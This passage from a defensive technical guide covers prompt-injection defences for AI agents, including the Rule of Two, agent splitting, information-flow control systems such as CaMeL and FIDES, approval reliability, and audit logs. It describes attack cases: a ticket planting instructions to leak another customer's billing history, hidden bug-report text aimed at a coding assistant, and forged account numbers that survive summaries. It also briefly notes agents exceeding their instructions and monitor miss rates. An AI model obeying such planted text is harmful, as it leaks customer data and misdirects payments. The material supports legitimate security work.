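- **C:** It can change state or communicate externally.

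An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision by a person or some other reliable check. A new session starts with an empty context.

Meta gives three hypothetical examples, each of which restricts a different property.

| Agent | Properties it keeps | How Meta restricts the other one |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | A and B | A person confirms bookings and payments, and the agent can't open addresses it has constructed |
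| Web research assistant | A and C | The browser runs in isolation, with no saved logins and little private data |
| Internal coding agent | B and C | A filter selects data by who wrote it |

An agent may also change its combination of permissions partway through a session. For example, it could research a topic on the web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems.

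Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes the rule's diagram as labeling any combination of two properties "Safe". This seems too generous, since tampering doesn't require private data. Meta's definitions partly resolve this objection, because a customer database counts as a sensitive system, so an agent that reads tickets and edits customer records has all three properties. The post's example email agent, which has only A and C, works in a test environment. But the result depends on what a company considers sensitive. A team that doesn't consider its public help pages sensitive could conclude that an agent may edit them unsupervised after reading a stranger's ticket.

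Evoke Security (2025), a security company, objects that requiring human interaction "shifts the burden to the user, which we know fails." That is too sweeping, since people do catch some bad actions, but Meta itself warns that a user may confirm a warning blindly. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. It also accepts that human approval suits some background tasks poorly, and it is researching whether other agents could supervise instead.

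The single-session scope is a weakness for any agent with write-back, because a new session clears the agent's context but not what it wrote to the wiki. If the agent copied a stranger's claim from a ticket to a wiki page, Meta's filter by author would catch it only if the page still had a provenance label pointing to the ticket.

Meta acknowledges that the rule also doesn't cover mistakes. An agent that read only internal pages would comply with the rule but could still move customers to the withdrawn Saver plan.

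### Splitting the support agent

The support agent has all three properties, and supervising every step would defeat much of its purpose, so the company divides the work between two agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance recommends this kind of separation, with strict controls on what one agent passes to the next.

| | Ticket reader | Account agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | The ticket and approved web pages | Fixed-format fields, the wiki, the repositories and one customer's record |
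| Writes | Fixed-format fields and a standard acknowledgment | The customer's record, wiki pages, pull requests and draft replies for staff |
| Private sources | 0 | 3 |
| Outside-visible channels | 1 | 0 |
| Leak paths | 0 | 0 |

The ticket reader passes the account agent a complaint type and a product, each chosen from a list, along with a date, an amount and any error number. The ticket software supplies the customer's identity. A program rejects any field in the wrong format. The ticket reader cannot add a free-text summary, because a summary could carry planted instructions to the account agent.

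The account agent could still encounter strangers' text in other places, such as the customer's name, so a program withholds the name from the agent and inserts it into the finished reply. The company also hides repository comments from the agent and checks the wiki for text copied from old tickets. Poisoned text could still reach the agent through code written by outsiders.

| Setup | Leak paths | Customer records one planted ticket can reach |
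|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 6 | 50,000 |
| Token limited to one record | 6 | 1 |
| Composed addresses also blocked | 3 | 1 |
| Agent also split | 0 automatic, 3 through staff | 1 |

The last three paths remain because an employee can still send a draft reply that contains something from the wiki, the repositories or the customer's record.

The split makes the agents less useful. The account agent can search the code for an error number but never sees the customer's description of what happened. Twin Agent's results suggest that splitting agents hurts performance most on open-ended work. On AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks require the agent to plan around what it discovers, Twin Agent completed 13% of ordinary tasks, compared with 68% for an unprotected agent. Billing complaints are more predictable, so the split should cause fewer problems there, but employees will have to handle many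 of the bug reports.

A field can also have the right format but the wrong value. The ticket reader might record $20 as $200, or a customer might report a duplicate charge that never happened. The account agent can check both against the billing history, but not a claim that appears only in the ticket, such as a promise an employee supposedly made by phone.

If planted text in outside code reached the account agent, the agent could still damage one customer's record and all 2,000 wiki pages, and open harmful pull requests in 40 repositories. At the company's estimated costs, that comes to about $14,000. The company could have the agent submit its record and wiki changes as drafts too, for an employee to approve before they take effect. Reviewing the changes from 20 billing complaints a day, at two minutes each, would take 40 minutes.

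Using drafts is also the only one of the five changes that could stop the Saver error. The customer's complaint is genuine and every field is correct, so the account agent reads the outdated wiki page and proposes the wrong plan, just as the original agent did. An employee who checks the draft against the current price list will reject it, but one who checks it against the same wiki page will probably approve it.

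## Restricting what untrusted content may influence

Splitting the support agent by hand kept planted tickets away from customer records, but it also hid the customer's description of the problem from the agent that needed it. Information-flow control is a finer-grained alternative. A program outside the model attaches a provenance label to each piece of data the agent reads, works out the label of anything derived from that data, and checks the labels before each tool call. The program blocks only the calls that the labels disallow, so the agent keeps its tools.

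### Labels and the check before a tool call

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels with two parts. The trust part marks data as trusted or untrusted, depending on who could have written it. The secrecy part lists everyone who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people who may read both may read the result:

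(t₁, R₁) combined with (t₂, R₂) gives (the lower of t₁ and t₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

Here t is the trust level and R is the list of readers. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Nobody can reliably tell which sentences in a context influenced a model's next action. The simplest systems therefore give every action the combined label of the whole context. Before a tool call, the program can apply two rules:

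- The agent may change something only if the context and the values in the call are all trusted.
- The agent may send something only to people on the context's list of readers.

Suppose the support company applies the change rule to customer records and the sending rule to ticket replies. The agent can still open all 50,000 records, as it could before the company cut its permissions. Customer A files a ticket about a duplicate $20 charge, and the ticket also contains a planted instruction to look up customer B and include B's billing history in the reply.

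| What the agent reads | Its label | Label of the context afterward |
|---|---|---|
| The company's instructions | Trusted, anyone | Trusted, anyone |
| A's ticket | Untrusted, A and staff | Untrusted, A and staff |
| The public refund policy | Trusted, anyone | Untrusted, A and staff |
| A's billing history | Trusted, A and staff | Untrusted, A and staff |
| B's billing history | Trusted, B and staff | Untrusted, staff only |

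Before the agent opens B's billing history, it may send A a reply that lists A's own charges, because A may read everything in the context. Once the agent follows the planted instruction and opens B's history, that is no longer true, so the program blocks any reply to A. It blocks even a reply that doesn't mention B, because it can't determine what the model took from B's history. If the refund policy were an internal page, reading it would also have blocked every reply to A.

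The $20 credit fails the change rule once the agent has read the ticket. The rule prevents a stranger from using planted text to obtain a credit, but it also blocks a legitimate refund for A. CaMeL and FIDES, two systems from 2025, address this by keeping the ticket's text away from the model that chooses the actions.

### CaMeL: the plan comes first

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, fixes the agent's actions before the agent reads any untrusted content. It uses two models, a pattern Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that a planning model sees only the trusted request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the values the program needs. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

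For A's ticket, the program might have the second model classify the complaint. If it is about a duplicate charge, the program looks up the billing history of whoever filed the ticket, credits any duplicate and sends a reply. No step opens B's record, and the planted instruction can't add one because the planning model never receives it. The program can take only the branches the planning model wrote into it, so an employee would have to handle a ticket that needed any other step.

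Fixing the steps doesn't protect the values they use. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a program that reads a chat channel, extracts Bob's email address and sends Bob a message. A planted message in the channel could make the second model return an attacker's address instead. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that takes the tool's name, the values and their tags and returns "allow" or "deny". A policy might deny any message to an address that came from an untrusted source.

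A sandbox, which limits the systems a program can reach, is a coarser control. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an attacker can still have the agent send private data in a plausible-looking message. The paper also criticizes CaMeL's use of Python, because the language's error handling and flexible types make it difficult to provide strong guarantees about data flow.

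CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it. If a policy requires approval for large credits and the program contains no approval step, the agent does all the earlier work before the credit fails. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before any tool runs and returns the failing path to the planning model for repair. It can also enforce requirements that cover an entire run, such as closing every incident ticket the program opens. It treats loops cautiously, so it may reject some safe programs.

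### FIDES: labels while the agent plans

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, which lets the model choose its actions one at a time. When a tool returns data that would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, for example to forward an email, without seeing the contents.

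When a task requires knowing something about the untrusted text, FIDES can ask a second model that has no tools to answer yes or no, or to choose from a fixed list. Such an answer is too short to carry a planted instruction, since a yes or no conveys one bit and a choice among eight complaint types conveys three. The company can therefore decide to let the agent act on the answer, even though untrusted text influenced it.

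With this arrangement, A gets the refund. The second model reads the ticket and chooses "duplicate charge". The planning model looks up A's billing history, finds two $20 charges and issues the credit. It takes the amount from the billing system rather than the ticket. The planted instruction reaches only the second model, which can at worst choose the wrong complaint type. The company's two separate agents pass fixed-format fields for the same reason, but FIDES hides only the data that would change the label.

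### The first results on AgentDojo

Most evidence on these systems comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the chat program Slack. It tests security by combining those tasks with planted goals, such as sending money to an attacker. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports 629 such cases. The benchmark measures usefulness by the share of ordinary tasks an agent completes, and security by how few planted goals it carries out.

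CaMeL's developers report that it completed 77% of tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack of the kinds it covers succeeded. It used 2.7 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) states more cautiously that CaMeL eliminated "nearly all" injections. CaMeL doesn't try to stop attacks that only change what a reader learns from a text, such as by making a summary misleading.

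Costa and colleagues tested FIDES mainly with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent, and none succeeded against FIDES with its checks on. When the researchers turned the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded, so hiding text in variables wasn't enough on its own.

FIDES's headline usefulness result is that it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent that also had label checks. Averaged over the four settings, the basic agent with checks completed 42% of tasks, FIDES completed 50%, and an agent with no protection completed 84%. FIDES's advantage over the basic agent doubled with o1, a reasoning model that handled variables better.

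Its perfect security score is also partly due to the labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company can't label fields this way because it doesn't know where the next attack will appear. The tests also didn't include the yes-or-no and fixed-list answers, so they don't measure the feature A's refund depends on.

### Systems from 2026

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) presents ELBA, in which the model writes its actions as small programs in the programming language Haskell. A Haskell program's type shows what the program may do, such as whether it can write files. ELBA checks the type before running anything and rejects a program that could do more than the task permits. After reading data, a program can call the model again to write another program, which faces the same or tighter limits. This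 lets ELBA adapt to what it finds, which CaMeL can't do because its program is fixed. An established Haskell library tracks the labels.

A comparison of ELBA and CaMeL used AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, each combined with five planted goals, for 105 pairs. Under one kind of attack with label checks on, ELBA completed the ordinary task in 43 to 52 pairs, depending on the model, and CaMeL completed it in 23 to 30. Without the checks, ELBA completed it in 78 to 93 pairs and CaMeL in 56 to 82. ELBA took about three times as long to run as CaMeL.

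Slack is a favorable setting for ELBA. Costa and colleagues classify 43% of Slack tasks as requiring the agent to see some data before it can choose the next action, compared with 5% of the office tasks. The two systems also enforced different policies, so the gap doesn't come from their designs alone.

Both systems resisted all 105 attacks with every model, even without checks, so this test couldn't show whether the checks worked. Zhou and colleagues then simulated the worst case by making the model that read a planted instruction treat that instruction as its task. Up to 42% of attacks succeeded without checks, depending on the model, but none succeeded in 2,940 runs with checks. This is stronger evidence than a low score on fixed attacks because the result doesn't depend on the model recognizing an attack. The researchers didn't test CaMeL this way, but they expect its design would also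 resist these attacks.

AgentDojo resets the agent after each task, so it doesn't test attacks that take effect in a later task. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that saves an invoice containing an attacker's bank account on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. Their system, also called SPA, makes one complete plan per request, as CaMeL does, and checks the labels along the entire plan before running it. It saves results with their labels. When planning a later request, the model sees only a description of each saved result, such as "Acme invoice", and the program retrieves the contents and the original label during execution. If SPA rejects a plan, it ends the request, so an attacker can't benefit from repeated revisions.

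To test this, Girrens and Wang extended AgentDojo to sequences of requests. Attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time on the extended version and never on the original benchmark. The checks lowered usefulness by nearly half in both tests, mainly because many ordinary tasks require acting on outside information. Hiding saved contents from the planning model was less of a problem. When a later request needed a saved result that was available, SPA retrieved it about 90% of the time with the checks on.

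Labels can also stay with ordinary files. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a command shell that tracks which files and websites a command reads and stores their combined label with any file the command changes, so the label still applies if a later session opens that file. The shell prompts a person for approval only when an action would break a rule. On office-style tasks, it made about one-sixth as many approval requests per completed task as a permissive sandbox that required approval for everything it couldn't prove safe, but it completed 7.9 percentage points fewer tasks. When the researchers allowed no approvals and gave attackers full control of the model after an injection, no attack succeeded.

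*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes separate authority checks for each field of a tool call, the call's effect and whether the call should happen at all. For example, an error log might legitimately supply the path of a broken file. A small program checks that path and releases it for one field only, so the log can't also choose the tool, mark the change as approved or cause a second attempt. The content of a code change needs its own authorization, because a well-formed change to the right file could still contain harmful code. In 400 tests on code repositories, the agent safely completed 231 tasks, and no unauthorized field, effect or call got through.

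Secrecy labels can help even when nobody plants an instruction. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026), outsiders asked an agent to fill in part of a shared document. The agent included private health information because the task looked like ordinary teamwork rather than a request for data. The paper's system, FlowSeal, checks every write and share against the owner of the data, regardless of how the model interprets the request. It lowered leakage in this attack from 52.2% to 0.5%. FlowSeal still relies on a separate model to compare the proposed text with the protected records, so it can miss paraphrases, and it isn't designed to stop prompt injection.

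The table sets usefulness beside security. The tests and starting points differ, so the figures are best compared within a row.

| System and test | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Attacks that succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, AgentDojo | 84% | 77% | None of the kinds it covers |
| FIDES, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 84% | 50% | None |
| CaMeL, Slack pairs, Claude Opus 4.7 | 66% without label checks | 23% | 0 of 105 |
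| ELBA, Slack pairs, Claude Opus 4.7 | 84% without label checks | 50% | 0 of 105 |
| SPA, AgentDojo | 53% without label checks | 29% | 0% |
| SPA, sequences of requests | 63% without label checks | 35% | 0.2% |
| Context-to-execution integrity, code repositories | – | 58% | None observed |
| FlowSeal, sharing private data | 76% with the best other defense | 72% | 0 to 3.3% of private items leaked |

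FlowSeal enforces only secrecy and loses little usefulness. The large losses occur in systems that also require trusted data for consequential actions. CaMeL's own result, a 7-point loss, is the exception, but its much lower score on the Slack tasks suggests that the size of the loss depended on the mix of tasks, the policies or both. CaMeL also let attacks through in the tests of RATION, so a score of zero on AgentDojo doesn't guarantee the same result with tools and policies that the benchmark doesn't cover.

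### What the checks guarantee

If the labels are right, the policies are complete and every tool call passes through the check, text in a ticket can't determine which actions the agent takes. This holds even when the planted text completely misleads the model, so rewording the text doesn't help the attacker. These systems are much better at preventing wrong actions than wrong values.

A false value in a permitted field can still pass, as it could between the company's two split agents. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) write in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* that labels determine whether data may flow to an action but don't establish that the value is correct. The outdated Saver page is a harder case because an employee wrote it, so it counts as trusted and the wrong plan passes every check.

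Pandey and colleagues propose that agents compare independent sources. If an attacker can corrupt up to k of them, the agent needs more than 2k sources in total to be sure of finding the correct value. For example, if one source may be corrupt, the agent needs at least three. With only two, it can notice a disagreement and stop, but it can't tell which source is right.

Sources count as independent only if no single corruption could change several of them. The relevant measure is the smallest number of organizations an attacker would have to corrupt to remove all the evidence for a value. That number is one when the support, sales and billing agents' wiki pages all recommend Saver because of one old page.

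There are rarely enough independent sources. Of 70,966 people, companies and other entities on sanctions lists, about 15% appeared on lists from three or more separate authorities, and that is probably an overestimate. None of 450 software packages had three independent records of its origin. For a value with a single source, such as a supplier's bank account, Pandey and colleagues require a match against a list the company already trusts. Checking against a current price list would catch the Saver error in a similar way.

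Labels also don't stop every leak. FIDES blocks direct copying of private data, but an outsider can still infer private information from the agent's choice of actions. If the agent opened one public website for customers in debt and another for everyone else, the websites' owners would learn whether a customer was in debt. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two indirect leaks against their own system, one of which used errors the attacker triggered.

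### How labels spread

The combining rule only makes labels more restrictive. If the support agent updates a wiki page after reading a ticket, the page becomes untrusted, and so does the context of every agent that reads it. If the support agent makes five more pages untrusted each day, 500 of the company's 2,000 pages are untrusted after 100 days. A run that opens four pages at random then has a 68% chance of reading at least one untrusted page (1 − 0.75⁴), after which the change rule blocks the run from editing any record.

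*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes the same problem with summaries, where one untrusted item can cause the whole summary to be marked as untrusted. It suggests summarizing trusted and untrusted text separately, labeling each claim instead of each document, or keeping untrusted results in variables as FIDES does. At the support company, an employee could review a page and mark it as trusted again, though that only helps if the employee checks the facts.

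Dropping labels when they become inconvenient would let a stranger's claim pass as company policy again. The program that runs the tools has to attach the labels, based on which tool returned the data, because labels read from the text itself are unreliable. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which one planted line defeated a check that relied on such labels in most of the runs the check would otherwise have caught.

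Someone also has to write the policies. Girrens and Wang note that CaMeL can express rules that simple label comparison can't, such as requiring a recipient to come from a particular source, but its protection then depends on every tool's policy being correct and complete. Santos-Grueiro's system rejects any field that nobody has classified. This is safer than the default in a deployed form of FIDES, which, according to Narisetty and colleagues, treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

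The support company's source inventory already lists who can write to each field. The company still has to decide who may read each field, which rule each tool needs, and which short answers from untrusted text the agent may act on. RATION, CaMeL, FIDES and SPA all treat the user's request as trusted, so the company also has to supply the task itself and treat the whole ticket as data.

### Attackers who adapt

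Narisetty and colleagues warned in June 2026 that researchers had tested defenses of this kind mostly against attacks written in advance. Earlier defenses that trained or filtered the model had also looked strong in such tests. But when other researchers designed attacks to get past 12 of those defenses, most of the defenses failed more than 90% of the time.

Their own experiment covered only Progent, which uses a language model to turn the user's request into a list of permitted tools and limits on their arguments. An ordinary program enforces the list. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, Progent lowered the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack adapted to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. Usefulness under attack fell from 45% to 27%.

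The defense held, but this is modest evidence. The adapted attack did worse than the standard one, so it was probably weak, and the researchers didn't test CaMeL or FIDES. Their argument for systems outside the model is still reasonable, because an attacker who has fooled the model must also find a harmful action that the rules permit, and better wording alone doesn't create one. The worst-case test of ELBA supports this for one set of policies.

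### Authorization after a summary

Summarizing a long context can corrupt the record of a person's request, which makes rules derived from that request less reliable. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, November 2026) reports on 1,108 automatic summaries in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The agents inserted every summary as a message from the user. Progent treats the latest user message as the request, so it may derive permissions from text that the user never wrote.

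One test of this involved a rent payment. The user gave the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice listed a different account but contained no instructions. After the software summarized the conversation, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions derived from the summary allowed a payment to the notice's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%). When a stronger model wrote the permissions, the rate was 59%. Permissions derived from the user's own words never allowed it. In another test, an agent working from the summary sent the money to the wrong account in 33 of 80 runs.

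Progent normally writes its permissions once, at the start of a session, which would have avoided this failure. Fei and colleagues had it write new permissions for each request because, under the original method, the agent completed the second task in only 7 of 60 cases, compared with 41 of 60 after the change. The danger therefore comes from a change that most companies would need to make.

Recent models usually flagged planted instructions when they wrote a summary, but they rarely flagged a planted account number. Fei and colleagues prove that better models can't fully solve this. Let p(genuine) and p(forged) be the chances that a system which sees only text permits an action based on a genuine record or a forged one. Then:

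p(genuine) − p(forged) ≤ TV

TV is the same distance measure as in Pant and colleagues' theorem, applied here to genuine and forged text. If an attacker copies the format of a real notice exactly, TV is 0 and the system accepts the forgery as often as the original. Only information from outside the text, such as a record of who sent it, can distinguish the forgery from the original.

The remedy is to let the agent read the summary but give the permission system only the user's own messages, which the software authenticates on arrival and copies unchanged. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the permission system permits nothing. In 40 attacked runs, the attacker succeeded 7 times without this change and never when only the agent read the summary. The agent completed 19 of the user's tasks when the summary arrived as a tool result, compared with 27 in the original runs without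 a summary. The permissions could still be too broad when the user hadn't named a recipient.

CaMeL did better than Progent because it attaches authority to individual values. Attacks on CaMeL still succeeded in 3 of 36 banking runs after a summary. They never succeeded when the researchers removed the planted text from the summary, so the summary had carried that text past CaMeL's separation. In October 2026, OpenAI changed the part of Codex that reviews risky actions so that it no longer treats summaries as the user's words.

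Summaries can also lose limits that someone has set. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average, whereas most constraints survived when they were extracted separately. In another study they cite, 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system kept a claim but lost the restrictions on how far an agent could rely on it. Storing an authority label with each memory stopped the unauthorized actions that this loss caused.

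The same could happen in a long support dispute. A customer writes that an employee has approved a $200 refund, and 60 messages later the summary lists the refund as approved but not yet issued. The company's limit of $50 per ticket may be missing from the same summary. The company therefore keeps the limit in the program that checks tool calls, and that program looks for approvals in the billing system instead of the conversation.

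## Approving, logging and undoing writes

Some bad writes, such as a move to the withdrawn Saver plan, will get past the checks described so far. A company can ask a person to approve writes before they happen, or let them happen and rely on finding and undoing the bad ones. The choice depends mainly on which writes the company can undo.

### Reversible, correctable and irreversible writes

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, list three conditions for restoring a system exactly. Somebody must have saved the complete earlier state. Whoever restores it must already have permission to write it back. And outsiders must not have seen the changed version or acted on it.

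A write that meets all three conditions is reversible. If it fails one, the company may still be able to correct it at a known cost, for example by refunding an overcharge. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of sending a cancellation message after a mistaken notification. A write is irreversible if no later action can make up for it.

| Write | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Internal note on a customer record | Reversible | The log keeps the old text, and customers don't see notes |
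| Wiki edit | Reversible until someone acts on it | The page history keeps the old version |
| Plan change or credit | Correctable | The customer may already have seen the new price |
| Email or ticket reply | Irreversible | A correction doesn't unsend the first message |
| Disclosed password | Irreversible | A new password recovers nothing that an intruder has already taken |
| Deleted backup | Irreversible | The company has nothing to restore from |

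Whether a write is reversible can depend on timing. If an agent puts a customer on the wrong plan, the company can undo the change while it exists only in the database. Once the customer reads a reply confirming the new price, the company can only correct it. Delaying such replies by an hour would give staff an hour to undo the change first. Some services also accept undo requests only for a limited time. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that a service return this deadline with the result of each call. A company that usually takes eight hours to notice a bad write would usually miss a one-hour deadline.

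A tool's name is a poor guide to whether its effects can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi tested whether an unsaved draft survives closing and reopening a browser tab. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a formatted editor was lost in all three. They also rated 536 tools, and of the 203 that have any effect, they labeled 115 irreversible. These labels are provisional. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched.

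### Which writes to hold

The account agent, the half of the support agent that edits customer records, changes about 30 records an hour, or 240 in an eight-hour day. If each approval took two minutes, an employee would need the whole day to approve every change.

The company therefore holds plan changes, credits and replies to customers for approval. Reviewing the plan changes and credits takes about 40 minutes a day. The company also holds wiki edits, because other agents may copy a mistake from the page before anyone notices. Address corrections and internal notes go ahead without approval. Deleting backups needs no approval rule, since the agent no longer has permission to do it.

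Holding only writes for approval would miss leaks through web requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs to see which actions different rules would have held. They could link a successful attack to a particular action in 29 runs. A rule based on reading and writing held 18 of those actions. A second rule, which also covered requests to unapproved web addresses after the agent had read data, held all 29. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the second rule raised approval requests only from 1,895 to 1,904. All the runs used one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the exact figures may not carry over to newer agents.

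### What the approver must see

An approver needs the exact change, its destination and the source that prompted it. For the Saver error, the screen might show this:

| Item | What the approver sees |
|---|---|
| Change | Plan: Standard, $35 → Saver, $20 |
| Destination | Record of customer 20417, who will see the new price |
| Source | Wiki page "Billing plans", version 7, last edited 19 months ago |

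The age of the page gives the approver a reason to check the current price list. The screen should also link to everything else the agent read in that run, since any of it may have influenced the change.

Many products show much less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes prompts that read "Allow this action?" without any context. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found uninformative approval requests in 31. For instance, a request to run a setup script names the script but doesn't list the files it will change.

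The approver may also see different text than the agent does. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that IBM researchers ran on proprietary agent products in 2025. One product was an assistant that worked on a bug report when a developer tagged the report. Its development team treated the tag as consent to everything the assistant then did. The testers wrote bug reports containing instructions that the assistant received but the web page didn't display. A developer could read the whole page, find nothing wrong and tag the report.

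The second product let users build agents that ran code on the provider's servers. It had few restrictions because its developers expected users to add their own safeguards before deploying an agent. This also relies too much on users, but only the first test directly concerns whether a person can review an agent's actions before it takes them. An approval screen should therefore show the raw text the agent received, including anything a browser would hide.

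### How reliably people approve

Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Most requests are probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. Users do reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they are willing to object. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, so the 97% leaves out requests that users never see.

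In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks and replaced the text of one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. It then gave the same commands to its "auto mode" classifier, a model that reviews actions in place of a person.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| Testers early in a session | About 17% |
| Testers after 50 or more requests | About 5% |
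| All testers | 13.6% |
| Classifier | 89% |

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an employee would. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers, which would explain part of the decline. Even so, a company shouldn't count on a person to catch one bad request among dozens of good ones.

Surveys suggest that developers know they review permission requests inconsistently. In Salerno, Gao and colleagues' *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. But 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

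*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. This fits the advice to show approvers the exact change, although careful people may simply be more likely both to inspect changes and to review actions closely.

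The best case for approval comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Every request described the action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved. People who reviewed each action separately blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94% of the necessary ones.

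Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of excessive actions, mainly because they set most rules to "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the ones they saw.

The gap between 59.6% and 13.6% probably has several causes. Yan's participants saw few requests, could understand all of them, and met a questionable one more than a third of the time. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single bad command in a long series. Approval therefore works best when requests are few and easy to understand. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* reports that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut its permission requests by 84%.

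A classifier can take over routine approvals, but it will miss some unauthorized actions. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A classifier that looks for destructive or unauthorized actions would also probably not stop a $20 plan change.

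If the outdated page produces eight wrong plan changes a day, an approver who catches 13.6% of them stops about one, and an approver who catches 59.6% stops about five. Neither rate was measured on price errors, so the company should measure its own approvers' rate. It can add a few deliberately wrong drafts to the queue each week, count how many the approvers reject, and make sure none takes effect.

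### A log that traces harm

Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions. In the products that Eykholt and colleagues tested, the agents' internal activity wasn't always logged, and existing monitoring didn't flag malicious actions because they came from trusted internal services.

To trace harm, the company needs a log that connects what an agent read with what it then changed.

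| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Run and time | Run 4817, 10:02 |
| Item read, with its version | Wiki page "Billing plans", version 7 |
| Tool call | Update customer record |
| Identity used | Token issued for ticket 9153 |
| Record changed, with old and new values | Customer 20417, plan: Standard → Saver |

The version matters because an attacker may change a page and later change it back. The old value lets staff restore the record without a backup.

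If the company stores reads and writes in two database tables, one query finds every write that followed a poisoned item:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT w.time, w.agent, w.record, w.old_value, w.new_value
FROM writes w
JOIN reads r ON r.run = w.run
WHERE r.item = 'wiki/billing-plans'
  AND r.version = 7
  AND w.time > r.time
ORDER BY w.time;
```

The query matches reads and writes from the same run, then keeps the writes that came after the agent read version 7. If the results include an edit to another wiki page, staff run the query again with that page and its new version. They repeat this until it returns nothing new.

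The results will include some harmless writes, because the agent may have read the page and ignored it. They will also miss some harm. If an employee copied the claim by hand, the log will have no entry for it. Claims that return through the agent's memory will show up only if the log treats each memory as an item that the agent writes and reads.

Shah and Kathrotia place audit logs outside the stores an agent can read or write, so that a corrupted agent can't erase the evidence. Zhong and colleagues point out that a code repository's history doesn't meet this requirement, because it sits in an ordinary folder that the agent may be able to delete. Audit logs also contain customer data, so the company has to restrict who can read them.

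*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 offered any way to roll back. It recommends storing each action with a reference to the records that justified it.

### Recovery in order

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) still lists incident response among the field's open problems. The steps below limit new damage before repairing old damage.

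1. **Stop the agent.** This includes scheduled runs and any agents it has started. Removing the bad page first wouldn't be enough, because its text may still be in the context of a run in progress.
2. **Revoke the agent's credentials and test them.** The agent may have disclosed a key, which would still work for an outsider after the agent stops. Staff should try each old credential and confirm that the service rejects it, since Cline revoked the wrong token and left the exposed one active.
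3. **Remove the poisoned source.** Staff keep a copy as evidence, then delete the text from the wiki, search indexes and caches. Shah and Kathrotia add that the agent's session history and memory also need cleaning, or a later run may reload the text.
4. **Find the dependent writes.** Staff run the log query and follow the results through any pages or files the agent edited.
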